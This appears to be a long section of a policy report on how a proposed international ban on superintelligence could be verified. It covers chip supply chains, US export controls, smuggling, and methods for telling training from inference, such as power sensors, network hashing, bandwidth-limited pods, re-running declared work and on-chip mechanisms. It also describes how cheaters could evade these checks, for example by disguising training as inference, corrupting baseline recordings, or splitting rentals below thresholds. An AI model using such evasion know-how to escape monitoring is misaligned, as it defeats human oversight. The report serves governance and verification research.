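TSMC builds the circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A lithography machine prints the pattern onto the wafer with light, one layer at a time, and the factory later cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that use it. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. Most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three factories can run.

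TSMC's lead is smaller in contract chipmaking as a whole, because that market includes simple chips for cars and household goods. TSMC had 72.5% of that market in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9%, and China's largest foundry, SMIC, had 5.4%.

A logic die needs a constant supply of data from stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) placed beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. TSMC then joins the die to the memory stacks using a method called CoWoS packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that the parts sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC controls nearly all the world's CoWoS capacity, and Nvidia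 has reserved roughly half the output expected in 2026, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*. Other companies test the finished chips and build them into servers.

| Step | Who does it | What a monitor could count |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Mostly Nvidia; also Google, AMD and Amazon | Orders sent to foundries |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML only | Machines and where they are |
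| Logic fabrication | TSMC, about 90% of the most advanced | Wafers and the dies cut from them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks made and shipped |
| CoWoS packaging | Almost entirely TSMC | Dies and stacks going in, chips coming out |
| Testing and server assembly | Several companies | Serial numbers and buyers |

### Which steps to watch

Scher and colleagues would start with memory production, logic fabrication and everything after it, and would also track EUV machines. Memory and packaging are the most informative of these steps. Epoch AI found that the four big AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Most wafers from an advanced factory become chips for phones and other products, whereas almost everything that reaches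 a CoWoS line becomes an AI chip.

Monitors could also compare the counts from different steps. If each chip needs five memory stacks, for example, and 5,000 stacks have gone missing between the memory factory and the packaging line, somebody may have made 1,000 undeclared chips. Defective dies make the comparison harder, because factories produce many of them. A manager who wanted to divert good dies could report them as scrap, so monitors would have to watch the scrap being destroyed.

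Even a very small share of untracked chips would matter. If factories made the equivalent of ten million H100s in a year and monitors tracked 99.9% of them, the untracked 10,000 could complete a forbidden training run in just over a day.

A chipmaker could avoid the checks on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging by designing a chip that uses neither, like the chips in gaming cards. Such chips are worse for training large models, but a determined government might accept that. Monitors would therefore have to watch the production of logic chips too. Scher and colleagues think monitors could easily tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its memory and its circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

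The nearest arms-control precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, each side could keep inspectors at the gates of certain former missile factories to weigh large vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them. Gate checks would not work for chips, because a few hundred fit in a van and nobody can judge a chip's abilities from the outside. Inspectors would have to work inside the factory, among some of the world's most valuable trade secrets.

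### What Article VI would require

Article VI of the MIRI agreement covers the production and sale of AI chips. Monitors would track the chips from fabrication until their installation in a declared facility. Any factory where monitors could not track production adequately would have to stop making AI chips until the agreement's technical body approved its monitoring arrangements. A factory that closed or switched to other products would stay under supervision until the technical body confirmed the change.

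The rules for sales depend on the goods and the buyer.

| Goods | Sales between members | Sales to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approval, with tracking | Presumed denial |
| Machines for making AI chips | The Executive Council must agree | Presumed denial |
| Other advanced chips, and machines for making them | No restriction under this article | Only with authorisation and tracking |

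Members could keep buying AI chips for permitted uses, which Scher and colleagues intend as a reason to join. Outsiders could still rent chips in members' datacentres, where monitors would check what the chips were doing. If that proved too generous, members could end outsiders' access to rented chips as well.

The rule in the last row of the table covers much more than AI chips. The agreement counts a chip as advanced if its maker used a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the processors in practically all modern phones and laptops. A country that stayed out would need authorisation for much of its ordinary electronics trade. This would put strong pressure on countries to join, but it would also hurt people whose government had no interest in superintelligence.

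Scher and colleagues propose stricter controls on chipmaking machines than on chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for many. A country might join the agreement, import the machines, build up its own industry and then leave. To prevent this, the Executive Council would judge each sale of machines by the risk that the buyer would divert them or withdraw from the agreement.

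Because the United States and China would each have a veto on the Council, ASML would need Chinese consent to equip a new TSMC factory in Arizona. The rule also applies to transfers within a country, so a Chinese toolmaker would need American consent to supply a Chinese factory. Each government could therefore block the growth of the other's chip industry. The present distribution of factories favours the United States and its friends and might last as long as the agreement did, so China would probably ask for something in return.

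The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would be meant to allow replacement of old chips and modest growth without letting any country build up a stock that would shorten its breakout time, the time it would need to build superintelligence after leaving the agreement. But a limit can do little about existing chips. A country that withdrew with five million H100-equivalents could match Grok 4's training compute in about 28 hours if it could use them all together. Limiting production could keep that time from getting shorter, but could lengthen it only if owners retired chips faster than factories replaced them.

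If monitoring failed, Scher and colleagues would consider banning the production of AI chips altogether. As existing chips wore out, breakout times would lengthen, but people would gradually lose the AI services that run on those chips. Monitors would still have to check that factories were not making AI chips.

### Taiwan

The most important factories are in Taiwan, which governs itself but which China claims as its territory. Few countries recognise Taiwan as a state, and China would not sign an agreement that treated it as one.

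Scher and colleagues propose applying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities to AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has repeatedly declared itself bound by the treaty's principles. The IAEA inspects its facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI chips and accept routine inspections as well as inspections when a violation is suspected.

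Taiwan has a minor place in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but would be central to a treaty restricting AI chips, because TSMC makes so many of them there. Chinese officials would want to be confident in the chip counts at TSMC, but Taiwan would be reluctant to let them near its factories, which it sees as part of its protection against invasion. Inspectors from other countries could check the counts instead, if Beijing trusted them.

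The arrangement would also need an exemption from Article VI. The article sets a presumption of denial for machines going to anyone outside a member state, so it would cut TSMC off from ASML if Taiwan declared itself bound but did not join. Negotiators could fix this by treating Taiwan as a member for trade, but they would still have to decide who would represent it on a Council that included China and controlled Taiwan's largest industry.

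### American export controls since 2022

The United States introduced its controls on AI chips in October 2022. The first rule applied to chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions with slower links for China, the A800 and H800, and in October 2023 the government removed link speed from the test. It now relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,840. The 2023 rule set the limit for datacentre chips at 4,800, less than a third of that.

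In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world and sorted countries into tiers. No other government rule has come as close to the global coverage of Article VI. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

Trump also reopened some sales to China. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has more memory, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had refused such sales by default, but in January 2026 it began judging each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. A company could ship to China no more than half of what it shipped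 to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and chips passing through the United States were subject to a 25% tariff.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Three unnamed people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Yet deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). Beijing limited imports and wanted its companies to use Chinese processors. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, although several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

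Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to late October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. The US government never approved sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes the H200 as two generations behind the company's best.

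Congress may soon tighten the rules again. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The three bills had not yet become law.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and includes limits on renting chips abroad.
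- The Match Act would have the government negotiate with allies over the chip-making machines they sell to China, and then impose limits on foreign companies such as ASML. An earlier version would have forbidden those companies to service machines already in China, but the current one would let them do so with American permission.
- The Chip Security Act would require some means of checking where exported chips are.

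An industry group that includes Nvidia had called the location checks untested and possibly unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could carry out the checks (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). In late November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software.

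The bill would also accept periodic visits to the buyer's datacentre as a check. The blogger Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move incriminating hardware first. Inspections would have to be random or at very short notice.

All these measures are meant to keep the United States ahead of its rivals. BIS (2026) said its November rule was needed to protect national security while promoting American technology worldwide. Its announcement uses the administration's name for AI chips, "super intelligence" chips, but the rule doesn't limit what American companies may build with them. The Match Act's supporters hope it will make it harder for China to develop chips that compete with Nvidia's (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

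### Renting chips in other countries

For four years, the controls covered shipments of chips but not sales of computing power, which BIS had advised were not exports because they transferred no goods. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore still rent them in Malaysia.

The November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign datacentre if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or about 20 other countries under American arms restrictions. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts renting them out in this way, and middlemen who train models for Chinese companies. Datacentres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

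Suppliers also have to ask about a datacentre's customers. If the datacentre cannot or will not answer, the government will presume that the supplier knows of a violation. BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to these countries now need a licence unless an American company is receiving the chips and its supplier reports the details every month.

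Although the threshold is low by the standards of export control, it is 47 times the MIRI agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and 750 H100s could reach the agreement's training limit in about 15 days. BIS adds up the capacity of separate datacentres only if they are linked, so a Chinese company could apparently rent slightly less than the threshold from each of several unconnected suppliers.

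The rule may not survive in court. BIS had earlier supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress did not pass it. The law firm WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

Rented chips may be an important part of Nvidia's business. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's datacentre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, as The Vanguard USA reported in *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that it had enough other customers to make up the loss. Even if the forecast is several times too high, renting probably gave Chinese companies more computing power than the licensed sales that politicians argued about did.

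### How many chips are smuggled

The estimated 100,000 to one million chips smuggled into China amount to between 0.5% and 5% of a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia calls the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" next to the computing power China already has, but the company has an obvious interest in saying so, and its claim leaves out any smuggling that went undetected.

Prosecutions suggest that individual smuggling schemes can be large. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China servers and other AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. That sum would buy 80,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. The true number of chips may be lower, since servers contain other expensive parts, and the charges are only allegations.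 But if the charges are roughly right, a single group moved nearly as many chips as the low estimate gives for all smuggling into China, which makes that estimate look doubtful.

American authorities are also conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought chips from Nvidia, over suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it follows the export laws.

The controls have probably still done some good, judged by whether they keep rivals behind. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, and a company that needs 100,000 of them in one place can hardly rely on the black market. A rival that gets 5% of the world's chips illegally is still behind. A ban on superintelligence has to meet a much harder standard, because even 100,000 smuggled chips would be dangerous if one project collected them all.

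### China's own chips

Export controls bar ASML from selling EUV machines to China, but they cannot stop China from making chips. SMIC has to print its most advanced chips with older machines, which is slower and wastes more of each wafer. China still buys many of these older machines, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Some outside analysts expected several times as many. The figures for 2026 are less direct measures of AI chip production. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in the second quarter to about $3 billion, but it earns most of this from simpler chips. China's three largest foundries together had 8.5% of the world market that quarter, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). This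 fall does not mean that they are making fewer chips, because they lost share mainly to the rapid growth in TSMC's sales for AI.

These figures suggest that China is not catching up in manufacturing, which is good news for American officials. They are less reassuring for anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence, because 200,000 Huawei chips, even at half the speed of an H100 each, would have more than 6,000 times the computing power of the largest cluster that the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored.

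### What would change if China joined

If China joined the agreement, much of the chip smuggling would become unnecessary. Chinese companies smuggle or rent American chips because they cannot buy enough legally, and most presumably want to run ordinary AI products. Under the agreement, they could order chips openly for declared datacentres. The remaining customers for smuggled chips would be secret projects, which would be fewer but much more dangerous, and Chinese police would have a duty to help find them.

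The MIRI agreement would also simplify the problem of rented chips. BIS has to find out who is behind each customer because it objects to Chinese companies using the chips at all. Under the agreement, monitors would check what a datacentre's chips were doing, so who was paying would matter much less. The American rules on tracking sales and counting linked sites together would still be useful.

The H200 affair is also mildly encouraging because the Chinese government can evidently control large official shipments when it wants to. When it decided that it did not want hundreds of thousands of American chips, it kept them in Hong Kong, although some of China's largest companies were eager to have them. Nobody has shown that the government can stop small illegal shipments, which it has had little reason to do so far.

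The US government's record is a bad sign for an agreement that might have to last for decades. In less than two years, it published, ignored and repealed a worldwide licensing system, and loosened limits on chip sales to China before moving to tighten them again. Nvidia's lobbying influenced some of these decisions. A company that stood to gain tens of billions of dollars from higher production would lobby just as hard against a cap on output.

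American controls differ most from an international agreement in how they deal with Chinese factories. The controls work through companies in friendly countries, which the United States can pressure without China's help. An agreement would need monitors inside SMIC's factories, where the Chinese government could falsify records, and China would expect the same access to American factories. Keeping chipmaking machines out of China makes monitoring easier because it leaves fewer factories to inspect. But it also gives China a strong reason to build a supply chain that foreigners cannot interrupt, and monitors would have to cover each new Chinese supplier of machines or memory too.

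## Checking what declared chips are used for

Even if monitors tracked every chip from the factory to a declared datacentre, the chips' owner could still use them there to train a forbidden model. The MIRI agreement would let the chips keep running so that people could go on using today's AI. Its monitors would therefore have to distinguish inference, which the agreement permits, from training above its limits.

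Article VII of the agreement would require owners to accept continuous checks at every covered chip cluster. The technical body would choose the methods, which could include inspectors, cameras, sensors, features built into the chips and re-running some of the work that owners declare. It could also restrict how fast chips calculate or communicate. If these measures did not give the body enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. An honest owner could therefore lose the use of a datacentre just because the methods were not yet good enough.

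*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each meant to expose a violation even if the others fail. Three are technical and use network taps, physical sensors and security features in the chips. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, the paper concludes that states could eventually have confidence in such a system, but that cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

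Their conclusion applies to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Monitoring would be harder under the MIRI agreement, because 1,000 H100s could exceed its training limit in 12 days.

| Method | What it measures | What it can show | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Which equipment is present and who touches it | Nobody has moved, rewired or switched on the chips | The layout of the site and whatever visitors see |
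| Power sensors | Electricity use from moment to moment | The chips are probably training, or doing undeclared work | Little from a slow meter; possibly a model's design from a fast one |
| Network taps | Data passing between machines or leaving the site | Traffic does or does not match the declared work | Everything, unless the tap passes on only fingerprints of the data |
| Bandwidth limits | The speed of the links between groups of chips | The groups cannot easily train one model together | Almost nothing |
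| Re-running work | Whether declared work gives the declared result | The declaration is accurate | The model, code and data, to the machines that repeat the work |
| Features built into chips | The programs and data that a chip handles | What the chip ran | Only the contents of the chip's report, if the chip is secure |

### Inspectors, cameras and seals

The simplest methods are already common in other industries. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. In a datacentre, inspectors could count chips, check the cables and confirm that idle machines were off, but they could not see what a running chip was calculating.

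AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving inspectors much more access, letting them work alongside the staff of AI companies and datacentres, question them about their projects and examine digital records. Inspectors might direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search the records for possible violations. This access would make a large training run much harder to hide, but it would also expose a company's most valuable research to the inspectors. Inspectors who used the company's own AI agents would also be relying on a tool that the company controls.

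Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the monitors regularly. An employee who knew a declaration was false could then tell them. This needs no new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work against a small and loyal team.

Some datacentres belong to armed forces or intelligence agencies, which would not want foreign inspectors inside. Article VII would let these sites rely more on automated methods and give inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues think this would make the agreement easier to accept, but admit that other members might consider it unfair. The automated methods are also the least mature, and they would be relied on most at the sites where a government could most easily run a secret project.

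### Power and network measurements

A power meter can detect the rhythm of training. Chips draw full power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and a large training run repeats this cycle about once a second. Power use during inference is less regular because users' requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work.

Nvidia's chips already record their own power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine of these readings, taken once a second, to recognise training without seeing any code, data or model parameters. The method was about 98% accurate across nine types of chip. But the owner's software reports the readings, so a dishonest owner could falsify them.

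An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. A program used these samples to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's parameters.

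Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested each disguise against a detector built from examples of the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% under the fourth until they added a test for the parameter update. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, so a cheat would need more chips or more time, and either would give inspectors a better chance of detecting the training.

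Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that needs no examples of cheating. It learns the pattern of supply current that the declared work produces on a particular chip and raises an alarm when the current departs from that pattern. On an H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work that matched the declaration.

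In a large datacentre with a separate sensor on each of 100,000 chips, that false-alarm rate would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A large training run would involve thousands of chips, so monitors could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, but nobody has tested this. The method also depends on a genuine recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that an owner who corrupted it could make the detector miss hidden training without any sign of trouble.

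A single power meter for the whole building would be cheaper. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of the training runs whose operators didn't try to hide them. When operators used the best disguise the researchers found, it detected at least 87% of runs within a day. In small experiments, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

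These results come from simulated electricity data. The simulated training run accounted for 90% of the AI chips' peak power, which makes it much easier to detect than a small run in a building otherwise used for inference. A run on 1% of the chips in a datacentre of 100,000 H100s would break the MIRI limits within two weeks, and a meter for the whole building might well not detect it.

Power readings can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design or parameters, or the text users had typed. A meter that takes two readings a second would reveal far less than a probe that takes ten million, so negotiators would have to trade off detection against secrecy.

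Network taps raise the same problem more directly, because they copy the data itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), an Oxford Martin School report, examined several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It proposed "digital perimeters" that would create a fixed record of a cluster's traffic for later checks.

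Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this purpose but have not built it. It would sit on every data line into or out of a datacentre and calculate a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but could later pick some and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, though it would not stop the training itself.

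### Limits on the links between chips

Inspectors could make training impractical instead of watching for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes dividing a datacentre into "pods" of perhaps a hundred chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between them. Engineers could do this in existing datacentres with ordinary network equipment. Inspectors would need access to the building to check the cables, but would learn nothing about the owner's models.

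Suppose each pod can send one gigabit per second to the others, and a company wants to train a model with 100 billion parameters across many pods. Each pod works through its own share of the data and calculates a small correction to every parameter. The pods must then share these corrections before they start the next step. At two bytes per correction, each pod has to send 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, which takes at least 1,600 seconds. If the calculation takes one second, the chips then sit idle for about 27 minutes.

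The same limit barely affects inference, because a pod that holds a whole copy of the model only has to send out its answers. Cankaya and colleagues say that chatbot services typically add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token (a word or piece of a word). A pod producing 100,000 tokens a second would therefore send about 160 megabits a second, a sixth of what the limit allows.

The limit does not restrict training inside a pod, though. A pod of 100 H100s could exceed the MIRI agreement's training limit in 117 days. Smaller pods would take longer, but might be too small to run the largest models at a reasonable speed. Training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit, so the agreement would restrict research into them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest an adjustable cap on the number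 of linked chips or their total bandwidth as an alternative to fixed pods. Governments could tighten such a cap as training methods improved.

Reinforcement learning makes training much harder to distinguish from inference. Developers now use it heavily to teach models to reason and to carry out long tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computation.

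Pods could produce these attempts separately and send out only text, so a bandwidth limit would hardly slow that part of the work. The adjustments would still need fast links. Each pod would also need a new copy of the parameters from time to time, though not after every attempt. Sending a copy would take about 27 minutes in the example above.

A power sensor would have similar trouble, because a chip producing practice attempts for reinforcement learning is running inference, and its electricity use would probably look like inference too. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp's test nor Kimpson's included reinforcement learning. To recognise it, monitors would have to know whether the answers went to customers or to a training program, and whether the model's parameters were changing. If every chip in a datacentre runs exactly the same model this month as last month, nobody has put a newly trained one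 into use there.

MIRI suggests a more lasting solution: making chips that cannot train models at all. Companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but a determined government might be able to train models on them, so manufacturers would have to design new chips that prevent it. Even those chips could run a model through practice tasks and supply its attempts to other chips for reinforcement learning.

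### Re-running declared work

An owner could declare everything its chips did and keep the records. Inspectors would choose some of the work at random, repeat it on chips they trusted and compare the results. According to Cankaya and colleagues, if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much work the datacentre does, so inspectors could check a huge site with a fairly small set of computers.

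The comparison is difficult because AI chips round their numbers and may add them in a different order each time, so answers can differ slightly between runs even when the owner is honest. *DiFR* (2025) treats this as a statistical question. The owner states the exact model, the precision of the arithmetic, the settings and the random numbers used to produce an answer. The inspector repeats the calculation and tests whether rounding could explain the differences, or whether the owner probably used another model or other settings.

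A training run would take far too long to repeat in full. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes recording it in blocks, each with its own starting point, so that a checker can repeat any block without the ones before it. The checker's result has to match the owner's within a set tolerance. Owners might still be able to invent records that pass a partial check, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such records among the unsolved research problems.

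Re-running declared work shows whether the declaration is true, but cannot find undeclared work. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine it with "compute accounting", in which inspectors use power readings to estimate how much computing the chips did and check that the declared work accounts for all of it. If a datacentre's chips were busy for 24 hours and its declared work should have taken 20, the owner would have to explain the other four.

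Such estimates are imprecise, so Baker and colleagues think outside sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing, but the MIRI agreement can tolerate very little. In a datacentre with 100,000 H100s, a 5% error would hide the work of 5,000 chips, which could reach the training limit in a little over two days. Inspectors could reduce the error by putting a sensor on every chip, but governments would then have to make and install millions of sensors.

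Inspectors cannot repeat a company's work without its model and data, which the company most wants to protect. Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks in a separate cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors would provide and secure the chips so that the company could not fake the result. The company would control the surrounding room and everything that left it, and might let out only a pass or fail result. Building this cluster should be possible, although each side would need a lot of confidence in its own guards.

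### Mechanisms built into chips

A chip with a feature called secure boot runs only approved basic software, which could keep a signed record of every program and model the chip used. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector run an agreed test on a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot safety test with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

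Baker and colleagues consider this potentially the most precise method, since every other technique relies on inferring a chip's work from outside, but they think current chips are probably too insecure for it. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke into a certified Intel security component, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies. Makers usually cannot repair hardware faults in chips they have already sold. Replacing just four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

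In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security estimated that developing good on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years. Their estimate assumed a government that would secretly try to break the mechanisms but would suffer badly if caught. They thought less secure versions might be ready within months. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that they knew of no significant progress, so they expected development to take another two to five years. Making enough new chips would take longer still, although they hoped engineers could modify existing ones in a year or two.

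A separate processor guarding each AI chip might be easier to secure, because it would not have to be fast and its makers could concentrate on security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a small processor that would sit beside the chip in a tamper-proof case and could, for instance, count the total FLOP of a run across many chips. But each government would still have to trust hardware that the other side might have altered. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique can reliably rule out hidden changes by a very capable opponent.

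Some of these mechanisms could also switch chips off. Article VII would allow the Executive Council to disable chips remotely if it could not verify their use. The United States and China would each have a veto, so neither could shut down the other's datacentres alone, but either could presumably also block a shutdown of its own datacentres if it were cheating.

By the second half of 2026, engineers were building small working systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two. Amodo, a hardware company that also hosted the H200 chips for the power tests, is combining network taps with the *DiFR* method on one rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Both companies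 have an interest in the field's growth, and a rack is tiny compared with a datacentre of 100,000 chips. Still, these projects are an advance on the proposals of 2024, and the field most needs independent attempts to defeat the methods.

### When existing models do the research

So far the problem has been to tell inference from training, assuming that inference with existing models is safe. That assumption fails if a model can do much of the work of inventing a better one. Suppose a company asks a permitted model to design a more efficient training method. The chips are running inference, the model is the one the company declared, and re-running the computation gives the same output. The company would pass every check, and only someone who read the output would see a problem.

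Scher and colleagues say that monitors can check whether someone is creating a new model much more easily than they can check whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence. On that basis, an agreement could concentrate on training and leave most inference alone.

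That judgement is harder to rely on now. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed human help. Both companies benefit from looking advanced, and a model that leads a quarter of the work does not necessarily make research a quarter faster. But even if the companies exaggerate, the models have clearly become more useful for research since August 2025.

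Limits on training would still slow research done by AI, because somebody has to test each new method, usually by training a model with it. But the MIRI agreement would leave tests below 10²² FLOP unmonitored. If tests that small could reveal much better methods, monitors would have to look at what people asked existing models to do.

AI companies already scan conversations for some dangers, such as attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know how thorough these scans are. AI research would be harder to recognise, because the code for training a forbidden model may look much like the code for a permitted medical one. An automated system could read the conversations and pass only suspicious ones to human inspectors. This would protect most users' privacy from the inspectors, but a machine would still read everything they wrote.

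A narrower approach would apply only to AI companies and others with the staff and chips to do serious AI research. Amodo suggests proving that the model a company uses for its own research is a specific one that has passed certain tests. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also proposes faster work on verification as one way to manage such research. AI Frontiers sees preventing a rapid cycle of AIs improving AIs as one of the main uses for its resident inspectors, who could ask researchers what tasks they had given the models.

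None of this would apply to people who run published models on their own hardware. Sixteen H100s can run far fewer copies of a model than a large datacentre can, and published models are usually weaker than the companies' best. But Scher and colleagues warn that the more capable AI becomes before an agreement begins, the harder and more expensive it will be to check that people use chips only for permitted purposes, and that this might eventually become impossible.

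## Better algorithms and the ban on research

Monitors would enforce fixed limits of 16 H100-equivalents for an undeclared cluster and 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run. Each year, developers could train more capable models within those limits, because they keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data.

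Suppose it is safe today to leave 16 H100s unmonitored, and the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After one year, 5.3 chips could do what 16 can do now. After two years it would take 1.8 chips, and after three years 0.6, roughly the speed of two good gaming cards. To keep the same protection, a government would have to lower its limit every year, and by the third year the limit would be less than one chip.

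The training limit weakens in the same way. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times what the MIRI agreement would allow. If methods improved threefold a year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match Grok 4 after about 5.7 years, or after about 3.5 years if they improved sixfold a year.

### How fast methods improve

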